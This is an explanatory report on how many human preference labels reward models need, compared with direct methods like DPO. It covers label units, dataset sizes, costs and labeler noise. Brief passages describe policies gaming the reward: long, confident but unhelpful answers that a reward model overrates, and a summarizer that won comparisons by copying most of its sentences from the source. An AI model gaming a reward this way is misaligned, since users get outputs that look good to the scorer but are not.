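# How many human preference labels reward models need, and whether training without a reward model needs fewer

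## Preference labels, reward models and the two ways to train on them

Developers of language models and image generators often tune them using human judgements about which of two outputs is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then tunes the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Other methods train the generator directly on the judgements, and some of the researchers who proposed them claim that they need far fewer judgements.

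The starting point is a pretrained generator, a network that has learned to imitate a very large collection of text or captioned images. Given a prompt, it produces something plausible for that collection, which is often not what a user wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using a half-sentence about the US president in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, continues it with the right name and then many stray facts about governors, executive orders and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has been tuned further, answers in two sentences and stops.

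Much of that difference is hard to write down as a rule, but people can pick the better of two outputs. For example, in one Reddit post, a nervous 20-year-old is about to go on his first real date, a bicycle trip to the beach. One machine-written summary mentions a date at the beach and includes his question about what to bring. Another also mentions his nerves, the cycling and that it is his first date. A person who reads the post and picks one of the two summaries produces one preference label. Researchers call the model being trained to generate outputs the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Formally, it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given a prompt x.

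### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a trainer needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each output has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

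When two outputs have equal rewards, the person has a 50% chance of picking either one. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring output, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set the level by convention, shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

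Under this formula, when the gap in reward is 1, about 27 judgements in 100 favour the output with the lower reward, and two people who judge the same pair independently agree only 61% of the time. The researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. If every pair had the same gap, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.65. Real pairs vary, so this is only a rough guide to how noisy a label is. A single label is weak evidence about its pair, and a reward model becomes useful by combining labels from many pairs that have features in common.

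Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than noise, though. Two people may want different things from a summary, and a model that gives each output one score can only average their preferences. More labels will average out the noise but won't remove these differences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the whole approach depends on assuming that preferences exist and can be measured, which some economists dispute.

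Fitting the reward model then means choosing its parameters θ so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For a chosen output y_c and a rejected output y_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. A pair that the model scores equally costs 0.69. If the model puts the chosen output ahead by 1, the cost falls to 0.31; if it puts the rejected output ahead by 1, the cost is 1.31. At a correct gap of 3 the loss is about 0.05, and the pair has almost no further influence on training. Nobody ever writes down a score. The scores are whatever numbers best reproduce the choices.

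Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a language model that could already summarize, adding a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs a single number. The reward model could therefore already read, and only had to learn from the labels which of the features it could already represent were important to people. Lambert writes that trainers commonly pass over the labels just once because further passes lead to overfitting.

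### RLHF step by step

OpenAI's summarization project shows the full procedure. The researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which gave them a starting policy. For each post, they then gathered summaries from the current policy, the starting policy, the original poster and various baselines. They sent batches of summary pairs to paid labelers, who picked the better summary in each pair. The researchers then fitted a reward model to all the labels collected so far.

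Next they tuned the policy against the reward model. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable. No person takes part in this stage, and it can run for as long as there is computing power to pay for. Afterwards the team could collect fresh labels on the new policy's summaries and repeat the process, though Stiennon and colleagues say they changed their data collection and training along the way, so they did not repeat exactly the same cycle.

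The score that the policy actually maximises contains a second term:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_ref is the policy before tuning, which stays frozen, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from it. If the tuned policy makes a summary ten times as probable as the starting policy did, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. The average log-ratio over the tuned policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned policy has moved from its starting point and is zero when the two are identical. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations use this KL penalty as of 2026.

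Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters for labels because the reward model was trained only on choices among certain outputs, and its scores for other outputs are extrapolation. A policy optimized hard enough will produce outputs that the reward model overrates, such as long, confident but unhelpful answers. Lambert regards this over-optimization as unavoidable with a learned reward. The KL penalty slows it but doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

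Direct methods update the policy from the human labels without training a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same Bradley–Terry model and KL-penalised objective.

### What the published figures count

Authors count labels in several units, so a claim that a method needs 1,000 or 100,000 labels is clear only if the unit is. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, each a choice between two summaries of one post, which is about as clear as such a figure gets. They also report that 123,169 Reddit posts remained after filtering, a larger figure that does not count judgements of machine output.

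When comparing two outputs, many labelers also mark how strongly they prefer one, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without a tie. Trainers mostly ignore the strength and use only which output was preferred. Lambert reports that Meta included preference strength in the reward model loss for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk with scale.

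Rankings inflate the count of preference labels. A person who ranks K outputs implicitly compares every pair among them, which gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. These pairs are not independent. Six separate yes-or-no choices could come out in 64 ways, but four outputs have only 24 possible orders, because someone who puts A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. The pairs also share a prompt and a few outputs. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on rankings of four to nine outputs. According to Lambert, the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch and averaging their losses, so that each prompt contributed one grouped update. This suggests that the ranked prompt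 may be a better unit to count than the pair.

Choosing one favourite from several options falls between comparing a pair and giving a full ranking. According to Lambert and colleagues, the first RLHF work on language models had people pick from a batch of four. Later projects moved to pairs. Commercial image generators such as Midjourney also show users several images and record which one they select. One choice from four yields three pairs, since the favourite is preferred to each of the others, but it doesn't show how the other three rank.

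| What the person does | Pairs for the loss | Possible answers | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of 2 outputs | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Picks the best of 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Ranks 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Ranks 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |
| Rates 1 output from 1 to 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.3 bits |

The last column gives upper limits, and real labels fall well below them because of noise. When two outputs differ in reward by 1, a choice between them provides only about 0.16 bits of information about which has the higher reward.

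Ratings differ from comparisons because a person judges one output at a time, such as an image or an answer, and gives it a mark or a thumbs up. A single rating yields no pair. Ratings of several outputs for the same prompt can yield many pairs if the trainer matches higher-rated outputs with lower-rated ones, but the number of pairs then depends on the matching rule as well as on the human work. Some methods train on the ratings directly. Stiennon and colleagues mention an earlier summarization project that learned its reward function from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. That number isn't directly comparable to Stiennon and colleagues' own 64,832 comparisons, because rating and comparing are different tasks.

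Other authors report the number of prompts. If a labeler ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, 10,000 prompts represent 10,000 ranking tasks and between 60,000 and 360,000 pairs. The reported size of the same dataset can therefore be below or above 100,000, depending on what the author counts.

Finally, some labels involve no people. In many experiments, a large reward model called the gold reward model replaces the human population. It scores both outputs, and the experimenters record the higher-scoring one as the winner. These labels require only computation, so researchers can produce hundreds of thousands of them and measure how quality changes with their number. But labels made this way are always consistent, while people often contradict themselves, so experimenters who want noise have to add it. Simulated labels are good evidence about the shape of the curve relating quality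 to the number of labels, but much poorer evidence about how many people someone has to hire.

In this report, a preference label is one human judgement on generated outputs, usually a choice between two. Figures that count something else are given with their unit.

### Labels, samples and computation

Label efficiency is the quality a method reaches per human label. It differs from sample efficiency, the quality per output the policy generates during training, and from compute efficiency, the quality per unit of computation. In RLHF, a policy can train on more samples without more labels, because the reward model, once trained, can score any number of new outputs. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and tuned a policy against the first model while tracking the policy's score on the second.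 The second score stopped following the first after roughly 150,000 training samples, which were outputs the policy generated for the reward model to score, not human labels.

Training can also take much less memory and time without reducing the number of labels. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) froze the main network and trained only small add-on matrices, which held less than 0.1% of the parameters for text tasks. On the Reddit summarization data, their reward model picked the human favourite in 79.7% of test pairs, against 78.7% for full training, and training used half the peak memory and ran at 1.7 times the speed. Both methods used the same number of labels, taken from existing datasets.

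According to Rafailov and colleagues, DPO's advantages are that it trains no separate reward model, draws no samples from the policy during fine-tuning and needs little adjustment of settings. These save computation or engineering time. The DPO loss takes the same input as the reward model loss, a fixed set of prompts with a chosen and a rejected output for each, and none of the listed advantages implies that this set can be smaller.

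Sample efficiency and label efficiency coincide in one arrangement, where people judge the policy's outputs while it trains, with no reward model in between. Someone has to judge every output the method uses, so a method that learns from fewer samples also needs fewer labels. If the same algorithm is tested with an automatic scorer instead of people, it may be just as sample-efficient, but the claim that it needs fewer human labels is then a prediction.

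Any figure for label efficiency also needs a fixed measure of quality. For a reward model this is usually accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. For a policy it is usually a win rate. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Accuracy and win rate need not rise together, because a policy can exploit the errors of a fairly accurate reward model. Direct methods also have no separate reward model to test. A fair comparison of the two routes therefore has to compare the policies they produce.

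Two questions remain. How many preference labels does a reward model need to reach a given quality? Does training without a reward model produce an equally good policy from fewer labels?

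## Where the figure of 100,000 labels comes from

The claim that a reward model needs more than 100,000 labels appears in *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion without a reward model. The method uses as few as 500 human judgements per task, and *HERO* says this avoids the "over 100k training samples typically required to train a reward model for unseen data". It cites two papers for the figure, the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues and Diffusion-DPO, in which Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to image generators in 2023.

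"Training samples" presumably means preference labels here, since reward models train on those. The phrase "for unseen data" narrows the claim a little, because it suggests a reward model that has to score prompts and images outside its training set, which is harder than sorting one batch of pictures for one person.

### What the cited papers trained on

Rafailov and colleagues used large datasets. For dialogue, they used a public dataset from Anthropic, which they describe as 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a human choice between them. For summaries, they used the labels that Stiennon and colleagues had gathered. Their third task, writing positive film reviews, used no human labelers. They took the first few words of 25,000 reviews and had a language model complete each one four times. For each review, a sentiment classifier then picked the more positive completion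 in each of the six possible pairs, which produced 150,000 labels in total.

So two of the three datasets are above 100,000, which is probably what Hiranaka and colleagues had in mind. But the DPO paper doesn't measure how many labels a reward model needs. Its authors fitted reward models to compare DPO with ordinary RLHF. For the film reviews, they trained the reward model for three passes over the pairs and kept the version that did best on held-out pairs. They never refitted it on a half or a tenth of the pairs to see how much accuracy it would lose.

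The paper's closest evidence on how many labels are needed is a plot for the dialogue task. It shows how often GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred the DPO policy's answers as training went on. The policy reached its best performance fairly quickly, which if anything hints that it didn't need all 170,000 conversations. But this result is about DPO and doesn't show how many labels a reward model needs. The researchers used public preference datasets at their existing size because, they write, one would like in practice to reuse such datasets instead of gathering new judgements.

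Hiranaka and colleagues report that Diffusion-DPO was trained on 851,000 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices between generated images. But Diffusion-DPO is a direct method, as Hiranaka and colleagues know. Earlier in their paper, they use the same figure to argue that Diffusion-DPO needs too many labels to be useful for personal or unusual tasks.

The citations don't establish that reward models need more labels than direct methods do. If the size of a training set shows how many labels a method requires, then a direct method requires 851,000 pairs, and DPO requires the 170,000 conversations as much as any reward model trained on them does. If size doesn't show this, then the citations don't establish how many labels reward models require either.

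The evidence does support a weaker claim, that by 2023 researchers who tuned generators on preferences could often get more than 100,000 pairs and used them when they could. Someone who wanted a reward model for a new kind of taste, with no public dataset to borrow, might reasonably look at those projects and expect labeling to be expensive. On this evidence, the word "typically" is defensible as a description of practice, but "required" is not.

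### From 700 labels to over a million

Researchers first used reward models with deep reinforcement learning to save labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players without showing them the score. A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward for everything it does, and these agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could afford to pay people to grade. Instead, people compared pairs of one- or two-second video clips, and a reward model fitted to their choices supplied the rewards.

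The authors taught one agent to keep level with the other cars in the driving game Enduro, answering about 1,300 questions while it played 4 million frames. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The authors estimated that using a separate reward model reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000.

That saving is relative to having a person grade everything the agent does. DPO doesn't work that way, so the 2017 result can't settle whether a reward model needs fewer labels than DPO. It does show that reward models gained their reputation for needing more labels fairly recently.

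That project used few labels. Contractors and authors compared 700 pairs of clips for each simulated robotics task, 5,500 for each Atari game, and 800 to 1,300 for each new behaviour, such as a backflip. Each reward model covered only one task.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to pretrained language models. It used 5,000 labels, each a person's choice of the best of four outputs, to train a model to continue fiction in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and up to 60,000 to train one to summarize news articles or Reddit posts. In each case the policy trained on 2 million of its own outputs, so the reward model scored 400 outputs per human label in the style tasks and about 33 in the largest summarization runs.

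The 60,000 labels cover fewer than 60,000 distinct questions, because the team sent 5% of its questions to five labelers each to measure agreement and counted every answer. If that share held throughout, the labels correspond to about 50,000 questions. A year later Stiennon and colleagues worked with 64,832 choices between two summaries, and none of these projects reached 100,000 labels.

OpenAI counted its InstructGPT data by prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, of which labelers wrote 6,623 and customers supplied 26,584. Labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which yields between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The validation set had another 17,887 prompts.

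The Anthropic dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has two halves. For the first, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful response at each step. For the second, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. The researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so the workers made more judgements than the dataset contains. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use such data, all of Anthropic's reward models had trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training on this dataset.

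Later that year Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-generated comparisons for harmlessness. About 57% of the combined total involved no human choice between outputs.

The largest human count in this group is Meta's, for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, in each of which an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. Meta combined these with about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, most of them drawn from websites. StackExchange accounts for 1,038,480 and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset for 74,882. The Stanford dataset infers preferences from votes on comments. According to Sidahmed and colleagues, it counts one comment as preferred to another only if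 it has more votes and hasn't been visible for longer. Another 33,139 comparisons are labelled "synthetic". Meta lists all of these as human preference data, so a reader who takes the total of about 2.9 million as the number of comparisons made by hired annotators will overestimate that number by more than a million.

A dataset can also exceed 100,000 labels by using simulated ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes 278,496 pairs that an existing reward model labeled.

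In the table, "scraped" means that someone worked out a preference from behaviour on a website, without asking anybody to compare two outputs.

| Year | Project | Purpose | Size and unit | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | One simulated robotics task | 700 pairs of clips | Human |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | One Atari game | 5,500 pairs of clips | Human |
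| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | One style of story continuation | 5,000 choices from four | Human |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of one kind of text | 60,000 choices from four | Human |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 pairs | Human |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | General instructions | 33,207 ranked prompts | Human |
| 2022 | Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | General dialogue | 166,353 pairs, by Meta's count | Human |
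| 2022 | *Constitutional AI* | Helpfulness | 135,296 pairs | Human |
| 2022 | *Constitutional AI* | Harmlessness | 182,831 pairs | Machine-made |
| 2023 | *Llama 2*, Meta's own data | General dialogue and safety | 1,418,091 pairs | Human |
| 2023 | *Llama 2*, StackExchange | Added to Meta's own data | 1,038,480 pairs | Scraped |
| 2023 | *Llama 2*, Stanford data | Added to Meta's own data | 74,882 pairs | Scraped |
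| 2023 | Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | Images from text, direct method | 851,000 pairs, by HERO's count | Human |
| 2025 | *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Comparison of training algorithms | 278,496 pairs | Machine-made |

The number of human labels grew by a factor of about 2,000 in six years, while their purpose widened from teaching a single robot movement to covering anything a user might ask a chatbot. Models and budgets also grew, so the column of sizes doesn't show how many labels reward models needed.

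### One dataset, several sizes

Papers report different sizes even for the same dataset, such as Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Sidahmed and colleagues count 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, or 86,000 together. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and machine feedback, gives just over 40,000 training examples for each half. *Llama 2* lists 122,387 for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness, and Rafailov and colleagues report 170,000 in all. The harmlessness counts are close, but the largest helpfulness count is almost three times the smallest. The most likely explanation is that some teams loaded only part of the helpfulness data.

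Counts of the OpenAI summarization labels vary just as much. Stiennon and colleagues announced 64,832 comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* counts 92,000 in the same project's data, and *Llama 2* counts 176,625. Stiennon and colleagues also released the comparisons they had used for evaluation, and the larger counts may include some of those.

For each dataset, some published sizes are above 100,000 and others are below it, so the same dataset could be cited as proof that reward models use more than 100,000 labels or as a counterexample. Because the result depends on how the labels are counted, the threshold can't be very informative about how reward models learn.

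### Labels used and labels needed

Suppose Q(n) is the quality that a method reaches on some task after training on n labels. The number of labels it needs for a chosen quality q is then the smallest n that gets there:

$$n^*(q) = \min\{\,n : Q(n) \ge q\,\}$$

A project that trained on N labels and reached quality q has shown only that n*(q) is at most N. To show that a method requires 100,000 labels, someone has to train it on fewer and find that it falls short of q. Good results from training on Pick-a-Pic's 851,000 pairs or Meta's 1.4 million don't establish such a requirement. Projects that succeeded with few labels or tried several dataset sizes are more useful for estimating the minimum.

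For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained policies from 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels and found similar performance, with a decline only below 5,000. When people compared the 5,000-label policy with the 20,000-label policy, they preferred the 5,000-label policy 48% of the time for happy continuations and 47% for descriptive ones. Against the untuned model, the 5,000-label policy won 88% and 86% of comparisons, respectively. If the team had run only the 20,000-label experiment, they would have reported a reward model trained on 20,000 labels, and readers could not have known that 5,000 would have done about as well.

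The same experiments also show how hard it is to establish a lower limit. A policy trained for descriptive style with 2,500 labels did badly, but the authors think this was an accident of that reinforcement learning run, not a sign that 2,500 labels are too few. They leave error bars off these comparisons because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they regard as the largest source of uncertainty.

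The summarization results were even less clear. On Reddit posts, people preferred the policy from 60,000 labels to the one from 15,000 in 79% of cases, but the policy from 30,000 labels beat the one from 60,000 by 60% to 40%. On news articles, both results reversed. The 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one by 62% to 38% but lost narrowly to the 15,000-label one. The authors suspect noise. These results don't establish a minimum number of labels, even though the team was directly studying the effect of label numbers.

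How many labels a reward model needs also depends on the task, even when the method stays the same. With 700 human labels, Christiano and colleagues trained agents that nearly matched agents given the true reward on all their simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 labels, their Atari results were mixed. The Qbert agent never learned to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of that game are confusing to judge, in which case more labels of the same kind might not have fixed the problem.

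The number of labels also depends on how broad a range of tasks the reward model covers. Christiano and colleagues fitted a new reward model for every game, so seven games at 5,500 labels each come to 38,500, already more than the number of prompts in the InstructGPT training set. A reward model for a general chatbot has to cover cooking questions, bug reports and rude messages with one set of parameters, unlike a reward model for happy story endings. *HERO* compares 500 judgements for a narrow task, such as generating a photo of exactly one blue rose in a vase, with the 851,000 pairs of a general image dataset. The two differ in breadth as well as method. A fair comparison would use a reward model for the blue rose alone, and the 100,000 figure doesn't indicate how many labels that would take.

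Teams may also use more labels than a reward model needs because the labels are already available. Meta began with public datasets while it waited for its own labels. After its annotators had produced over a million comparisons, the team kept the public data because it had seen no harm from it and hoped it would help the reward model generalize. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from that decision about the minimum number of labels needed.

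Another reason is that the policy keeps changing. Meta's annotators delivered labels in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning the team collected fresh ones on the latest model's outputs to keep the reward model accurate. Meta went through five versions of the policy this way. Some of the 1.4 million labels therefore went to updating the reward model as the policy changed over several months, and a team that fitted one reward model for one policy wouldn't need them.

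Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and neither trained on all 2.9 million labels. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness labels plus a sample from the remaining sources.

Meta found that tens of thousands of demonstrations, in which a person writes the ideal answer, were enough, and it stopped at 27,540. It reported no such point for preference labels, and accuracy was still improving with the last batches. Stiennon and colleagues also found steady improvement, with accuracy rising about 1.1 percentage points for each doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 labels. On a curve like that, n*(q) depends on the q a developer chooses, and a slightly lower or higher q can halve or double the number of labels needed.

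Choosing q is complicated because quality depends on what the labelers reward. The summarizer that Ziegler and colleagues trained on Reddit posts with 60,000 labels won 96% of its comparisons with human-written summaries, largely by copying. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the post. The researchers concluded that some labelers were probably checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The 60,000 labels were plenty to satisfy the labelers, but another 60,000 of the same kind would probably have reinforced the copying, which the researchers had not wanted.

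The choice of test pairs can shift the target just as much. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the human choice on 63.2% of pairs in Meta's own helpfulness test. Agreement was 80.7% on pairs where the annotator had called one response significantly better, but 54.7%, close to chance, where the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure. Meta's researchers argue that accuracy on the clear-cut pairs matters most for improving the policy. If they are right, a useful reward model could need far fewer labels than one with high average accuracy.

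## Why so many labels are a barrier

Published prices for one human preference label in 2025 and 2026 range from ten cents to more than ten dollars, so 100,000 labels could cost from $10,000 to over $1 million. Labels are also slow to collect and often contradict one another, and for some tasks few people can make them. Most of these problems also affect methods that train without a reward model.

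### Money and hours

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the lowest prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which describes a family of reward models. They estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators. Some of the authors helped without pay, which may have lowered the estimate. Lambert puts the price at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per sample by dividing a 2022 project's crowdworker costs by the number of samples it collected. Their estimate excludes the cost of recruiting annotators and checking their work.

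The time per label depends mostly on how much the labeler has to read. Liu and colleagues report between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. At one minute each, 100,000 labels would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one person. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports 419 seconds per comparison for long answers to deliberately difficult questions. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which describes a preference dataset for models that handle images and text, reports an average of over eight minutes per question in one set of image tasks.

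| Source | Per label | For 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10–$0.70 | $10,000–$70,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30–$1.55 | $130,000–$155,000 |
| Lambert | $1 to over $10 | $100,000 to over $1 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | 280–8,300 hours |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 seconds | 11,600 hours |
| *MM-RLHF*, long image questions | over 8 minutes per question | over 13,300 hours |

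A large company can afford most of these sums. In an example budget, Liu and colleagues price 100,000 human labels at $0.50 each, for a total of $50,000, and suggest buying half as many and spending the other $25,000 on machine labels. A graduate student or someone tuning an image generator at home can't afford $50,000.

Collecting labels also takes time, even for teams with money. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At that rate, 100,000 would take 33 to 50 weeks. Hiring a vendor is faster, but Lambert says workers are scarce and vendors favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers throw out more of the early batches because the instructions still need correcting. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never reached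 a final model.

Removing the reward model doesn't remove these costs. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the chosen responses, then trained them with DPO. Training on 769 human labels, which cost $1,000, changed the models' helpfulness little. Human labels became competitive with much cheaper machine labels only at 10,000 labels, or $13,000. On summaries, an automatic judge preferred one model's output to the reference summary 41% of the time before training, 20% after 230 labels, and 42% after 6,000. These results come from one training recipe, but they show that a direct method can also need thousands of labels before it helps.

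Labelers spend most of their time reading, so one way to save money is to collect more feedback on the answers they have already read. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to compare two answers and mark the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the comparison alone. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers treated each rewrite as preferred to the version before it. An average annotation could therefore supply about ten preference pairs instead of one. Human judges rated the resulting model 169 Elo points above one trained on plain comparisons, although the 95% interval ran from 4 to 247. The researchers did not check that every rewrite was an improvement, and they say some intermediate versions may be worse than the originals.

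### Disagreement between labelers

In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors independently judged the same 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summary pairs, where coin-flipping would give 50%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by more than ten points. Banerjee and colleagues also cite 63% agreement for Anthropic's helpfulness data. The four annotators who judged long answers for CH-Wang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.47 on 100 items, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both answers are equally likely to win, that corresponds to about 73% raw agreement, the same rate Stiennon and colleagues found among themselves.

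A simple model shows what this does to the number of labels. Suppose that each label matches the majority preference with probability p, and that labelers make their errors independently. Two labelers then agree with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A wrong label cancels out a right one, so the average signal in a label shrinks from 1 to 2p − 1. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. To reach the same precision as with perfect labels, a trainer therefore needs more of them by a factor of

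$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2a-1}$$

| Agreement between two labelers | Labels that match the majority | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 1.7 times |
| 73% | 84% | 2.2 times |
| 63% | 75% | 3.8 times |
| 60% | 72% | 5 times |

At 60% agreement, a trainer needs three times as many labels as at 80%. This estimate is only a rough guide because it treats all pairs as equally hard. In reality, people disagree most about pairs that are nearly tied, and mistakes on those do less harm than mistakes on clear-cut pairs.

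Some teams respond by asking several people about each pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had three to five people judge each sample. The team kept only the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the sample if those three still differed widely. The published dataset has 40,476 samples, so it represents at least 121,000 human judgements, plus those the team discarded. Agreement is very high, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more) of 0.89. Because this was measured after the filtering, it is a poor guide to how often two people agree on a new pair.

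Repeated judgements of the same pair are an inefficient way to reduce noise. In the simple model with 73% agreement, a majority vote of three people is right 93% of the time, compared with 84% for one person. But each vote uses three labels, so the trainer needs about 4 labels to match one perfect label, compared with 2.2 if each label goes to a new pair. The extra judgements can, however, be used to find pairs that have no clear answer.

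Some disagreement between annotators is systematic. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) let 32 annotators answer "neutral", and some chose it much more often than others. Those who chose it often when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73, although only ten people did both tasks. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up on superficial cues such as text formatting, an effect they describe as under-studied. If the finding holds, conflicting labels can teach a reward model the wrong cues as well as slow its learning.

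DPO fits the same human choices as a reward model, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has no obvious protection from noisy labels. Selecting pairs carefully can help with either method. The Skywork annotators prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and they discarded any pair they couldn't decide on.

### Labels that age

Labels collected at the start of a project may become less useful as the policy improves. A chatbot makes many factual errors early in training, and labels from that stage teach a reward model to penalise them. Later, the chatbot's two answers to a question may both be correct and differ only in emphasis or tone, which the old labels barely cover.

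Meta collected labels every week because, according to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't exposed to the newest policy's outputs. Regular collection makes labeling a recurring expense. It also ties labeling to the training schedule, because the latest model has to be ready when the labelers are. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks of a contract and have to keep buying labels on outputs from models they don't trust.

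The benefit of fresh labels is less certain. Lambert calls the need for them "not well documented", though he cites research in which labels on a policy's own outputs worked better than popular collections of other models' outputs, and he notes that several developers reported gains from repeated rounds. Old labels stay accurate, since a person who preferred one answer last year presumably still does, and Meta kept its older public data without seeing any harm. Ageing labels are therefore a bigger problem for a company that retrains its chatbot every few weeks than for a team that tunes one model once. A fixed dataset for DPO can also become outdated as the policy changes.

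### Narrow tasks and personal taste

The D3PO and HERO papers, which present direct methods for image generators, make a different argument. Someone who wants a generator to stop drawing malformed hands, or to produce pictures that suit one person's taste, may find no ready-made reward model for that goal and no public dataset to train one on, so every label has to be new.

When the goal is to match one person's taste, that person also has to provide all the labels. At ten seconds per judgement, 500 labels would take about an hour and a half, and 100,000 would take about 278 hours. Few people would label for that long to get better pictures from a hobby project. Hiring more labelers wouldn't help, because their labels would reflect their own tastes.

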